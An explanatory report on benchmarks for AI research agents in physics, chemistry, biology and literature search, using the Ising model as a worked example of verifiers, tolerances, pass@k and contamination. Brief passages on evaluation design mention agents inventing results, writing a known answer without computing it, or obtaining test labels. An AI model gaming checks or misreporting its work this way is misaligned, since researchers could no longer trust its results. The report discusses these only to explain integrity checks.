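# AI Research Agents Beyond Machine Learning: Research-Level Coding in Mathematics, Physics, Chemistry and Biology

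## What research-level coding is and how it is tested

Research-level coding means writing and running programs whose correctness depends on scientific knowledge as well as programming. Physicists do it when they simulate a magnet, chemists when they compute the energy of a molecule, and ecologists when they model how species compete for food. Language models now do some of this work. A research agent is a language model that carries out research steps by itself, using tools such as a terminal, a search engine and a code interpreter. Much of the evidence of what these agents can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

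In ordinary software engineering, people decide what counts as correct. The owner of an online shop, for example, chooses how the checkout should behave, and programmers can write tests for that. A research program has to get facts right that nobody chose, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. It can run without an error message, draw a smooth curve and still be wrong by a factor of two, and only a person who knows the science, or a test written by such a person, will catch the error. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of scientific functions, also points out that scientists seldom publish their everyday scripts and often annotate them poorly, so language models have probably seen less of this code in training.

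Research-level coding lies between answering a science exam question and working at the laboratory bench. It involves choosing how large a simulation to run, when to stop it, and whether to believe the result, whereas most such decisions are already made in an exam question. Bench work relies on measurements of physical samples, which code alone cannot supply, although an agent may write the script that drives the instrument or analyses the readings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the skill that SciCode measures as the ability to "turn scientific knowledge into working code".

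### An example: the critical temperature of the Ising model

The Ising model is a drastically simplified magnet. Picture a square grid in which every site holds a tiny magnet, a "spin", that points either up (+1) or down (−1). Each spin interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. The energy of an arrangement is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all neighbouring pairs and J, a positive number, sets the strength of the coupling. Pairs that agree lower the energy and pairs that disagree raise it. Heat works against agreement: at temperature T an arrangement occurs with a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

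At high temperature the spins point at random and the grid as a whole has no magnetisation. Below a certain critical temperature most of them line up. According to Acharyya, Holovatch and Iglói (2026), in *100 Glorious Years of the Ising Model*, Kramers and Wannier determined this temperature in 1941, and Onsager solved the model without an external magnetic field in 1944. The transition on an infinite grid falls where sinh(2J/kT) = 1. That gives 2J/kT = ln(1+√2), and so

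kT/J = 2/ln(1+√2) ≈ 2.269.

*Scale invariance, fractal dynamics, and critical exponents at the phase transition* (2026) works through the derivation from Onsager's solution.

A computer can find the same number without using the formula. The usual method is the Metropolis algorithm, in which the program picks a spin and works out how much the energy would change if that spin flipped. It accepts the flip if the energy would fall, and accepts it with probability exp(−ΔE/kT) if the energy would rise by ΔE. Flipping a spin that agrees with all four neighbours raises the energy by 8J, so at the critical temperature the program accepts that flip about 3% of the time. After many millions of steps at each of several temperatures, the magnetisation shows roughly where the transition lies.

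### The same physics as four kinds of task

The simplest test is a question with a fixed answer, such as the value of kT/J at the transition. Grading takes almost no effort, and a benchmark can hold thousands of such questions. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the model derived the number or remembered it, and the model may not have written any code. An examiner can make recall less useful by asking about the three-dimensional case. Acharyya and colleagues note that this case has no exact solution and that physicists rely on approximate theory and simulation.

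The examiner can instead ask for a function. The instructions specify the inputs (a grid of spins, J, a temperature) and the output (the energy, say, or the grid after one round of attempted flips), and test cases check the result. Suppose J = 1 and all spins on a 4 × 4 grid point up, with opposite edges joined. There are 32 neighbouring pairs, so the energy must be −32. A common mistake is to loop over every site and its four neighbours, which counts each pair twice and returns −64. If the simulation takes its energy changes from that function, it still runs, but the coupling is in effect twice as strong and the transition appears at 4.54 instead of 2.269. SciCode includes a check that can catch this error, in which the code has to reproduce the transition near 2.269. Function tasks test whether a model can put a stated piece of science into code. They don't test planning, because the person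 who wrote the task has already chosen the method and divided the problem into steps.

In a reproduction task, the agent has to obtain the results of a published study again. Dolfi, Gukelberger and colleagues (2014) published a study of the Ising model meant for this kind of exercise, *A model project for reproducible papers*. They simulated grids with sides from 8 to 256, taking more than 1.28 million measurements for each setting. The magnetic susceptibility, a measure of how strongly the magnetisation fluctuates, peaked near a temperature of 2.275, which gave a rough estimate of the critical temperature. For a better estimate, they plotted the ratio of the mean squared magnetisation to the square of the mean magnetisation against temperature. The curves for different grid sizes cross close to the critical temperature, and extrapolating the crossings to an infinite grid gave 2.26934, with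 an uncertainty of 0.00006.

How much an agent shows by repeating this depends on what it is given. Dolfi and colleagues supply their scripts and a ready-made virtual machine, and an agent that has both mainly needs to run programs in the right order. An agent that has only the text of the paper must write the simulation, discard the early steps before the grid settles, fit the curves and estimate the errors. In both cases, the question and the approach are already chosen, and the paper prints the target number, which the agent could copy.

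An open-ended task states a research aim and gives the agent neither a method nor a known answer. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) includes a project in which the agent must find the laser setting at which a chain of strontium atoms becomes ordered. Near its critical point, the chain follows the same scaling laws as the grid of spins in the two-dimensional Ising model, because a quantum transition in a uniform system belongs to the same class as the classical transition one dimension higher. The agent has to find this connection in the literature, then decide what to simulate and write up the result. Of the four kinds of task, this is the closest to research and the hardest to grade. When an agent fails, graders cannot tell from the score alone whether it misunderstood the physics, picked too small a system or misread the brief.

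### The parts of a test

To give an agent the reproduction task, someone must first set up an environment: the files, installed software, data and computing power that the agent will have. These choices can determine the outcome before the agent starts. Dolfi and colleagues estimated that a full rerun would take a few hundred CPU hours on the machines of the time, whereas four processors running for ten hours provide 40. Under that limit, an agent probably cannot repeat the whole study and has to judge which grid sizes it can safely drop. This is a fair test of scientific judgment, but it does not test whether the agent can repeat the study faithfully.

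The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the agent stops or time runs out. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so a score measures the model and harness together.

A verifier is a program that checks an output against a rule or a reference value and returns pass or fail. (*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for the part of an agent that checks the agent's own intermediate results, but here the verifier always belongs to the test.) For the Ising task, it might read one number from a file and compare it with 2.269185. The test's author must also choose a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, the rough estimate of 2.275 passes, and the careful analysis earns no extra credit.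 With a tolerance of 0.001, the rough estimate fails. If the test instead requires agreement within two of the agent's own standard errors, even the published result fails, since 2.26934 is about 2.6 standard errors above the exact value. Dolfi and colleagues regard the two values as consistent, and most physicists would probably accept the result, but a verifier with that threshold would still reject it.

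The verifier also cannot detect whether an agent typed 2.269185 into the file without running anything. For this reason, and because research consists of more than its final number, some benchmarks add a rubric, a list of expert-written criteria that a person or a model uses to grade the work. A rubric for the Ising task might require the agent to test several grid sizes and explain how it estimated its errors. A language model or another agent that does the grading is called a model judge. You et al. use an agent as the judge because invented results often show up only in the logs and code, which a judge that reads only the finished paper would miss. An integrity check is a narrower test that compares the claims and numbers in a paper with the agent's recorded work. If the paper reports grids up to 256 but the log stops at 32, the paper fails, even if its critical temperature is right.

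### Counting successes

Agents do not behave identically from one run to the next, so testers often run each task several times. Suppose an agent tries the four Ising tasks three times each, with these (invented) results:

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question | pass | pass | pass |
| Function | fail | pass | pass |
| Reproduction | fail | fail | pass |
| Open-ended project | fail | fail | fail |

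Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the agent solves in one attempt. Using only the first column, it is 25%. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts at each task, so mean@3 is (3/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0/3)/4, or 50%. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@3 is 3/4, or 75%. When each attempt is graded pass or fail, mean@k is a steadier estimate of pass@1 than a single column, and some benchmarks, including FrontierPhysics, report the average over several runs as pass@1.

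Testers can also calculate pass@k for a k smaller than the number of runs. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the chance that k of those attempts, chosen at random, include at least one pass is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The agent passed the reproduction task once in three attempts, so two of the three possible pairs of attempts include the pass. Averaged over all four tasks, pass@2 is 67%.

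If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of passing, pass@3 would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The table gives 75% because the passes are concentrated on the easier tasks, and further attempts at the open-ended project may never help. Pass@k overstates an agent's usefulness when nobody can tell which attempt is correct. A user who has Onsager's formula can keep the run that gave 2.27 and discard the one that gave 4.54, but in new research three runs may give three different numbers with no formula to check them against.

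### Contamination

All of these scores measure ability only if the agent did the work itself. Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data or in what the model can look up during the test. The Ising transition is an extreme case. *Lab 11*, a course page from the University of California, San Diego, gives the formula, the value 2.269 and code for the simulation, and it is one of a great many such pages. A correct answer to the fixed question is therefore very weak evidence that the model did the work. A working simulation function is somewhat stronger evidence, though a near copy may also have been available to the model.

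Tian and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by choosing tasks that do not overlap with public datasets. Changing a task so that the remembered answer is wrong also helps. For example, if the coupling between vertical neighbours is half that between horizontal ones, the transition moves from kT/J ≈ 2.269 to kT/J ≈ 1.641, where J is now the horizontal coupling. The verifier can still get the correct value from exact theory, and an agent that recites 2.269 fails. However, the general formula for unequal couplings is also public, so an agent that recalls it has only an easy calculation to do. Blocking web access only stops the agent from looking things up during the test.

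### What it takes to check a result

The Ising example is unusually easy to test because a short program can check the answer, on small grids even without Onsager's solution. *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems* (2026) tests whether agents can find efficient exact methods for six Ising-type problems with at most 16 spins. Sixteen spins have 65,536 possible arrangements, few enough for a computer to sum over one by one and compare the total with the result of the agent's method. Checking is harder for one of the six, a magnet with random couplings on an irregular network, because it has no known efficient exact method. A program can confirm a sum over ten spins, but it cannot confirm in the same way that no efficient method exists for ten thousand.

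Other results need a long calculation before anyone can judge them. In three dimensions, the reference value comes from extensive numerical work and has its own uncertainty, so if the agent's result disagrees with it, either could be wrong. Even if a simulation is correct, testing a claim about a real material requires somebody to prepare a sample in a laboratory, warm it up and measure the temperature at which its magnetism disappears. Some judgements need an expert, such as whether a project was worth doing or whether its author worried about the right source of error.

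These differences exist between scientific fields as well as within them. Mathematicians can often have a computer check every line of a finished formal proof, while biologists frequently have to wait for an experiment. Physics and chemistry include problems of every sort. When a program can check the work, an agent can make a thousand attempts and keep whatever passes, and a benchmark can grade all of them overnight. The agent gets few attempts if each check takes a month of lab work or an afternoon of a specialist's time, and someone has to choose among them before the results are known.

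## Why tests of research agents cluster in machine learning

Most tests of research agents were developed in machine learning, the branch of computer science that trains models on data and that produced language models. This happened even though a program can check a simulated magnet about as easily as it can check a trained image classifier. Anyone judging whether an agent can do physics or chemistry therefore has to ask how far a machine learning score carries over, which depends partly on why the tests are concentrated in that field.

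### Counting the tests by field

Nobody keeps a complete register of these benchmarks, so a count has to start from lists that researchers compiled for other purposes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys "AI scientists", agents that carry out one or more stages of research by themselves, and catalogues 25 benchmarks and audits. It lists eight under machine-learning and AI research, although one of them, SWE-bench, consists of ordinary software repairs. Only ABC-Bench, which tests skills relevant to biosecurity, is specific to biology, and none is specific to physics, chemistry or mathematics. The survey's scope partly explains this. Ding and colleagues chose to focus on AI research because a reviewer can in principle rerun its code, and physics and astronomy papers were among the main groups they excluded when selecting agents to study.

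*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by a Princeton-led team, includes a table of 31 works. The team was looking for experiments in AI research and development, so most of the entries concern AI. LifeSciBench, a set of 750 life-science tasks from OpenAI, is the only entry that tests a single natural science. CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun published computational studies, and AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, extend beyond AI.

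*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence of a real imbalance, because the Allen Institute for AI built it to measure scientific research in general. It includes 11 benchmarks, some new and some adapted from earlier work, that range from literature search to complete projects. Six cover computer science, two cover biology and three mix several fields.

| List | Intended scope | Entries | Machine learning, AI or other computer science | One natural science | Several fields, or none in particular |
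|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Agents for AI research | 25 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Experiments in AI research and development | 31 | 28 | 1 | 2 |
| Bragg and colleagues | Scientific research in general | 11 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Computer science supplies 1,392 of AstaBench's 1,918 test problems, or 73%. Of these, 900 are data-science problems from DS-1000, and without them the share falls to 48%. In both biology benchmarks, the agent finds papers or answers questions from them. All six benchmarks that involve running code belong to computer science or to a mixture of fields, so AstaBench has no coding test for biology, physics or chemistry alone. The best agent in the 2025 paper scored 53.0% overall, a figure that depends heavily on computer science.

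Six reasons could explain why tests of research agents cluster in machine learning. Automatic tests need results that are easy to check. Machine-learning experiments run entirely on a computer and end in a score. The people who build tests know the field, and its papers, code and data are public. Many people also want to know whether AI can speed up AI research, and test builders may have expected less money from other sciences. Computational physics and quantum chemistry are useful comparisons for all six reasons, because their researchers also work on computers.

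### Cheap checks and experiments that end in a number

The cost of a test depends heavily on how testers grade it. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark built from the code behind four machine-learning papers. The researchers deleted one or more functions from the code, and the agent had to write them again, run the experiments and report the results. An attempt passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces. The researchers shortened experiments that involved long training, after confirming that the short version nearly always gave the same verdict as the full one. An average attempt with GPT-4o took about 11 minutes, and language-model charges were capped at $1.

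Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent an open research question, six days and $3,000 in model credits. They then asked researchers who had spent months on the same question to grade the resulting paper. At that price they could study only two questions.

When results are easy to check, testers can also measure how much repeated attempts help. GPT-4o solved 35.3% of the AutoExperiment tasks with one function missing in a single attempt, and 48.2% in at least one of five attempts.

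Machine learning suits tests of research agents because its experiments usually end in a score. The researcher holds back some data during training, then counts how many of the finished model's predictions on that data are right. A higher score is better, so nobody has to know beforehand what the best possible model would look like. MLE-bench takes 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and compares the agent with the people on each leaderboard. RE-Bench sets seven problems in machine-learning research engineering and compares agents with human experts under a time limit. PostTrainBench gives the agent a fixed time to improve a small language model, and a program then scores the model's answers to questions.

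In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) objected that tests like MLE-bench reward engineering more than research. Their eight tasks cover research problems such as learning from few examples, protecting privacy and making fair predictions. They still chose problems with a numerical score and a starting method that could be trained and evaluated within two hours. In the few-examples task, the starting method classified 65.5% of images correctly, and the best agent's version reached 82.3%.

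One drawback of this convenience, Ding and colleagues point out, is that an agent that stumbles on a good model or gets hold of the test labels scores the same as one that reasoned well. FML-bench also has a selection problem. Each agent can make up to 100 modifications in each of three rounds, and Zou and colleagues report the best result on the test data. With as many as 300 tries, some of the improvement may be luck that would disappear on fresh data.

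The need for easy checks and computer-based experiments largely explains why biology that requires growing cells has few automatic tests. It doesn't explain the gap between machine learning and computational physics, because physics simulations also run on computers and can be easy to check. For example, a short program can check a simulation of the Ising model against a known value. Some calculations can even be scored without a known value. In quantum chemistry, a variational method tries approximate descriptions of a molecule's electrons, and the energy it finds is never below the true lowest energy for the same equations. The lower of two results is therefore better, so a leaderboard could rank them much as Kaggle ranks predictions.

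Ding and colleagues rank fields by the strongest check each one allows. Formal proof in mathematics comes first, then executable tests of code, and physics is in the third tier, with simulators, measurements and conservation laws. Mathematics is nevertheless absent from the catalogue, so the quality of the check does not by itself decide where tests appear. Mathematics is probably missing partly because people who test theorem provers have their own benchmarks and seldom describe them as tests of research agents. That explanation applies less well to quantum chemistry. The survey cites El Agente, an agent built for that field in 2025, but the catalogue has no quantum-chemistry benchmark.

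### Who builds the tests, and what they build them from

People tend to build tests from work they know. Kirgis and colleagues needed research questions whose answers nobody had published yet. They used two, both from AI papers that members of their own team had submitted to a conference but not yet made public. AI researchers can do this easily in their own field. To do the same in condensed-matter physics, they would have to find physicists with suitable unpublished work and persuade them to spend days on grading.

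FrontierPhysics gives some idea of the effort involved. It received 182 proposed tasks and accepted 56, from 42 physicists at 26 institutions. Every task had to come from a project on which its contributor had spent at least two weeks, and the contributors estimated that the original projects took about 270 days on average. Other physicists then reviewed the tasks for faults such as unjustified numerical tolerances, which a programmer without training in physics would probably miss.

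The need for expertise is therefore a real constraint, and unlike ease of checking, it distinguishes computational physics from machine learning. Organisers can remove this constraint by recruiting experts, as FrontierPhysics did. The constraint explains why physics tests did not appear as a by-product of AI research, but not why so few groups sought out physicists earlier.

Public material also makes these tests easier to build. Kim and colleagues chose papers that other researchers had already replicated for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, so they knew the descriptions were complete enough to work from. All eight FML-bench tasks start from well-known public code collections. MLE-bench could reuse Kaggle's existing data, scoring rules and human results.

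The difference between fields here is one of degree. Some physicists also publish everything a tester needs, as Dolfi and colleagues did with their scripts and virtual machine for the Ising model. AI research is also less open than its reputation suggests. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run. Testers can also work without published material if they have the right contributors. Only 18 of the 56 FrontierPhysics tasks are based on research that the contributors had already published.

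### PaperBench as an example

PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an example of a test shaped by these conditions. As Kirgis and colleagues summarise it, an agent has to reimplement the empirical contributions of 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent starts from the description in each paper and must write the code itself.

The exercise is possible because an ICML experiment consists of code and data. An agent with enough computing power and time can attempt every step the original researchers took. If the same test used 20 papers from a chemistry journal, many attempts would stop at the first step that required synthesizing a compound. The tester would have to cut each paper down to its computational part, and an agent could then earn full marks without reproducing the evidence for the paper's main claim.

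PaperBench's builders could choose from a large public stock of papers and ask the papers' authors for help with grading. That help was important because replicating a whole paper does not produce a single number to check. The authors helped develop hierarchical rubrics, which divide broad requirements into smaller ones, and a language model applies them. For example, repeating one experiment might be divided into writing the training code, running it and obtaining a result that agrees with the paper. The grader can judge each part separately, so an agent that writes correct code but runs out of time still earns some credit. PaperBench also has a separate human baseline, which is easier to arrange when the testers work among people with the necessary skills.

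PaperBench therefore loses some of the easy, certain checking that attracted testers to machine learning. AutoExperiment keeps it by leaving most of the original code in place so that a program can compare the final numbers, but this also gives the agent much of the structure of the solution. Scores fall quickly as more functions are removed. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models passed almost none.

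Public papers also create a risk of contamination, which Ding and colleagues argue is most serious for tests of reproduction and discovery, because the papers that supply the targets are very likely in the models' training data.

The same design can be used outside machine learning, and it carried over to physics once physicists were available to write the grading criteria. PRBench, one of the physics tests in the comparison table that You and colleagues published, has 30 reproduction tasks graded with rubrics from experts.

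### Interest in AI that speeds up AI research

Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research and so improve the systems that do the research. Kirgis and colleagues give this as the reason for their study and note that the leading companies work from the same premise. In June 2026 Anthropic published a post called "When AI Builds Itself". In July OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, although the 81-page system card, the technical document released with the model, does not mention this. To judge such claims, outsiders need tests of AI research in particular.

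Only machine learning has this feedback. An agent that finds a faster way to train language models may give its developers a better agent, whereas an agent that finds a faster way to simulate magnets gives physicists a better simulation. This seems to be the best single explanation of why machine learning has more tests of research agents than computational physics, where results were also easy to check. In 10 of the 31 works in the Princeton-led table, agents try to improve AI models, training methods or the software around an agent, which fits this explanation.

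The evidence that interest in self-improving AI explains the clustering is circumstantial. It rests largely on what test builders write in their introductions, and they do not all give the same reason. Ding and colleagues say they focus on AI because code and experiments are easy to inspect. Interest in self-improving AI also does little to explain the 900 data-science problems in AstaBench, which would be useful to many kinds of researcher.

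Money is a weaker explanation. Tian and colleagues, who made SciCode, wrote in 2024 that other sciences had offered less commercial reward. This plausibly explains why companies first built coding tools for software engineers. But if expected revenue had decided which sciences got tests next, chemistry and biology should have come well before theoretical physics, since drug companies would pay for a capable agent. OpenAI's work on LifeSciBench fits that expectation, but the growth of physics tests does not, and most contributors to FrontierPhysics work at universities.

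### How far results carry over to other sciences

Some builders say that their results may not transfer. Kim and colleagues write that AutoExperiment covers only machine-learning papers and Python code, and that it is unclear how well the findings generalise to other sciences and programming languages. Bragg and colleagues describe AstaBench as "weighted towards CS" and plan to add more problems from fields such as biomedicine. Kirgis and colleagues warn that their findings might not hold even for other kinds of AI research.

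In AutoExperiment, agents had to fill in functions missing from an experiment's code, and Kim and colleagues ran some agents without the paper that described the experiment. With one function missing, GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper (34.1%) as with it (35.3%), because it could often work out the function from the surrounding code. The paper mattered more as more functions were missing, and with four missing, the agent without it failed every task. Agents also often paid more attention to the style of the surrounding code than to the paper's text. In a field where researchers seldom publish their scripts, an agent has less code to imitate and must get more of the science from the description. A good score with one function missing is therefore weak evidence that an agent could turn a physics paper into a program.

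AstaBench is large, but it also cannot separate the effect of the field from the effect of the task. That would require giving the same agents similar work in several sciences, and AstaBench tests biology through literature questions but computer science through both literature and code. If an agent scored higher in one field than in the other, either the subject or the type of work could be the reason. The three mixed benchmarks could help if their makers reported results by field, but they contain only 376 test problems in total, and 100 of those require tables that summarise papers.

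FML-bench has "for Scientific Research" in its subtitle, but all eight of its tasks are in machine learning. They may be good tests of whether an agent can improve an algorithm when a score is available after every change, but they do not test whether it can choose a physical model, notice that a simulation has not settled or recognise a physically impossible energy.

### Physics tests by late 2026

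The clustering had weakened considerably by late 2026, at least in physics. You et al. compared their benchmark, FrontierPhysics, with ten other research benchmarks and counted the physics tasks in each. Six of the 11, including FrontierPhysics, consist entirely of physics tasks. The 11 benchmarks contain 928 tasks, 610 of them in physics. Without FrontierPhysics, the totals are 872 and 554.

| Type of test | Benchmarks | All tasks | Physics tasks |
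|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and question answering | 2 | 131 | 91 |
| Parts of scientific workflows | 1 | 70 | 5 |
| Paper reproduction | 3 | 241 | 241 |
| End-to-end research | 5 | 486 | 273 |

Eight of the 11 use a program to check at least part of the agent's output, which confirms that physics always had problems suited to automatic tests.

The table is no more neutral than the lists that favour AI. Its compilers had built a physics benchmark and wanted to compare it with similar work, so they had no reason to include MLE-bench or RE-Bench. None of their 11 benchmarks appears in Ding and colleagues' catalogue, Kirgis and colleagues' table or AstaBench, although Ding and colleagues discuss one, ResearchClawBench, elsewhere in their survey. Some of the physics tests may have come out too late for the other lists. But the lack of overlap also suggests that each group saw mainly the tests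 closest to its own interests, and that counts from any one list exaggerate the imbalance in one direction or the other.

The number of tasks also doesn't measure how much research they test. One physics task may take an agent minutes, while another is based on a project that took a physicist most of a year. Many of the new tasks also follow the approach that machine learning benchmarks took earlier. Of the 610 physics tasks, 241 (about 40%) involve reproducing published papers. Only two of the benchmarks, ResearchClawBench and FrontierPhysics, grade the scientific paper that the agent writes at the end, and together they contribute 60 physics tasks.

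The table is much less informative about chemistry and biology. It separates physics from everything else, and five of its benchmarks mix physics with other subjects, which leaves 318 tasks without an assigned field. Biology also has a large test of its own, LifeSciBench, but its 750 tasks require written answers, which a model grades against rubrics from practising scientists. Kirgis and colleagues also mention a concurrent study by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in which agents wrote full papers in the natural sciences and experts compared them by hand with published originals.

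## Searching the literature outside computer science

Before an agent can choose a simulation method or interpret a measurement, it usually has to find out what others have done, as in the FrontierPhysics project on strontium atoms. Tools for this kind of search, and tests of them, also developed mainly around computer science. One reason, which matters less for coding, is that the builders needed free access to the papers as well as people who could judge them.

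### From a question to a cited answer

*AskChem* (Yan, Martiniani and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical chemist's question: which catalysts turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide using electricity, and at what Faradaic efficiency (the share of the electric charge that goes into making the wanted product)? The answer is scattered over many papers. An agent starts by rewriting the question as several short queries, such as "CO₂ electroreduction catalyst" and "CO Faradaic efficiency", because some search engines return poor results for long questions.

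It then usually combines two kinds of search. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It works well for exact terms but cannot match synonyms, as Shorten, Skaburskas and colleagues (2026) note in *IRPAPERS*, so it may miss a paper that has "carbon dioxide" where the query has "CO₂". Embedding search uses a model that turns texts of similar meaning into similar lists of numbers, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's.

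*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete system of this type. Its database holds 45 million open-access papers, split into more than 230 million passages of up to 250 words. For each question, the system fetches the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It also sends keyword queries to the search engine Semantic Scholar, takes the ten most-cited papers for each query, and adds ten results from a web search. A reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, then scores every candidate. A language model drafts an answer from the best passages, writes up to three comments on its draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises. Finally, it checks that the retrieved passages support the claims that need citations.

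OpenScholar follows these steps in a set order, whereas the language model in PaperQA2, an agent from the research organisation FutureHouse, chooses each next step. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, gave the model tools for searching, gathering evidence, following citations between papers and writing the answer. The model can change its keywords after a poor search. Accuracy fell significantly when they forced the tools into a fixed sequence, which they attribute to the agent being better at finding the right papers. The agent still cannot find papers that are missing from the index.

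### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the relevant papers that a search finds, and precision is the share of the returned papers that are relevant. Suppose an agent searches for papers that report both a catalyst for making carbon monoxide and its efficiency, and the collection contains 12 of them. If the agent returns 20 papers, including six of the 12, its recall is 6/12, or 50%, and its precision is 6/20, or 30%. If four of the first five papers are relevant, returning only those five would raise precision to 80% but lower recall to 33%.

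Testers write recall@5 or recall@20 for the recall within the first 5 or 20 results. They often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the list of 20, F1 is 37.5%. The highest possible F1 may be well below 100%. Only 12 papers are relevant here, so if an agent must return 20, even a perfect search has a precision of 60% and an F1 of 75%.

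A physicist who needs one trustworthy value for a simulation can accept low recall, but one who wants to know whether an experiment is new cannot. Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because someone must first find every relevant paper. If the annotators missed one, an agent that finds it is wrongly marked down on precision.

### Why computer science came first

Ajith, Xia and colleagues (2024) built *LitSearch*, a set of 597 literature search questions. They wrote 351 of the questions by taking paragraphs that cite a paper and having GPT-4 turn each into a question that the cited paper answers. They could do this because S2ORC, an open collection of academic papers, records where each citation occurs and which paper it refers to. They restricted the cited papers to the ACL Anthology, a free archive of research on language processing, because they had to check every question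 themselves and that was the field they knew.

For the other 246 questions, they invited 1,027 researchers to write questions about their own recent papers at ACL and ICLR, two conferences on language processing and machine learning. The collection to be searched holds 64,183 papers from the same two sources.

On questions with only a few correct papers, keyword search reached a recall@5 of 50.0%. The best embedding model reached 74.8%, and reranking by GPT-4o raised that to 79.2%. Google Search and similar tools reached at most 42.8%, though they could search the whole web. More recently, *Lacuna* (Weiss, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall@10 on LitSearch of 53.8% for its map of 733,795 machine-learning papers and 42.4% for OpenScholar. Both are below the older embedding model's recall@5, probably because that model had far fewer papers to choose from.

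Many physicists also post their papers on arXiv, the free preprint server, so open papers cannot be the whole explanation. The supply of annotators seems to matter more. For ScholarQABench, the test that accompanies OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues recruited physicists, neuroscientists and biomedical researchers as well as computer scientists, and each long answer took an expert about an hour to write. The test's computer-science part, ScholarQA-CS, has 100 questions with detailed rubrics, 42 of which Weiss and colleagues classify as machine learning or AI questions.

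AstaBench covers the computer-science part with its version, ScholarQA-CS2, which has 100 test questions that call for long answers with citations. Bragg and colleagues found that the best three tools scored about 85% or higher. Their PaperFindingBench has 267 test queries, also in computer science, that ask for the papers themselves. The search tools exclude anything published from June 2025 onwards, so later papers cannot change the right answers. A specialised agent beat the general ones by a wide margin, but Bragg and colleagues describe the task as far from solved.

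New tests of literature search still tend to stay within computer science. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) contains 2,095 queries about 210 machine-learning papers, drawn from public discussions between the papers' authors and reviewers. Different queries describe the same paper by its motivation, method or results. One embedding model found 98.1% of the papers with at least one of their queries, but only 15.7% with all of them. Tests such as LitSearch generally describe each paper in only one way, so they may miss this inconsistency.

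### Biomedicine as the exception

Researchers were evaluating biomedical search long before language-model agents existed. Wei and colleagues mention two such evaluations, TREC Genomics and TREC-COVID. Tool builders in biomedicine can start with PubMed, a free index of articles and abstracts run by the US National Library of Medicine. Chemistry's closest equivalents, Reaxys and SciFinder, are commercial products.

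The best-known test of agents in this field is LitQA2, which Skarlinski and colleagues built while developing PaperQA2. It has 248 multiple-choice questions, mostly about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer is in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. An agent can therefore rarely answer from general knowledge or PubMed's abstracts, and testers can check whether it cited the right paper.

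PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of the questions correctly. People with a doctorate in biology or a related science, or studying for one, averaged 67.7%. They had about a week, their institutions' journal subscriptions and a payment of $3 to $12 per question. Skarlinski and colleagues use the word "superhuman" in their title because of the agent's precision, meaning the share of correct answers among the questions answered. Precision was 85.2% for the agent, which declined to answer about a fifth of the questions, and 73.8% for the people. The agent was better at declining questions it would have got wrong, which is useful in research, but it did not answer more questions correctly.

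Biomedicine was probably the exception partly because it had PubMed and relatively open journals. It probably also helped that FutureHouse wanted an agent for biology and paid biologists to test it, much as FrontierPhysics later recruited physicists.

LitQA2 has also become less informative with use. According to *Aviary* (2024), 199 questions are public and 49 are held back, so newer models may have seen most of the set in training. AstaBench includes versions of it with 85 questions in all, and Bragg and colleagues kept only questions that their own search tools could answer. This makes the comparison between agents fair, but it also removes any question that an agent would miss because the paper is behind a paywall.

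### Paywalls

Herb (2025), in *Snapshot 2024*, used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, to calculate what share of the articles, reviews, books and chapters published in 2024 was open access. Ouvrir la Science's *Publication of the 2024 French Open Science Monitor* covers French research in more detail. Knowledgespeak's *IOP Publishing releases 2025 Highlights Report showcasing open access growth* gives a figure for one large physics publisher.

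| Publications | Open share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, worldwide, 2024 | 52% | Herb |
| Health sciences, worldwide, 2024 | 49% | Herb |
| Physical sciences, worldwide, 2024 | 38% | Herb |
| Mathematics, France, 2023 | 80% | Ouvrir la Science |
| All fields, France, 2023 | 67% | Ouvrir la Science |
| IOP Publishing, research articles, 2025 | 51% | Knowledgespeak |

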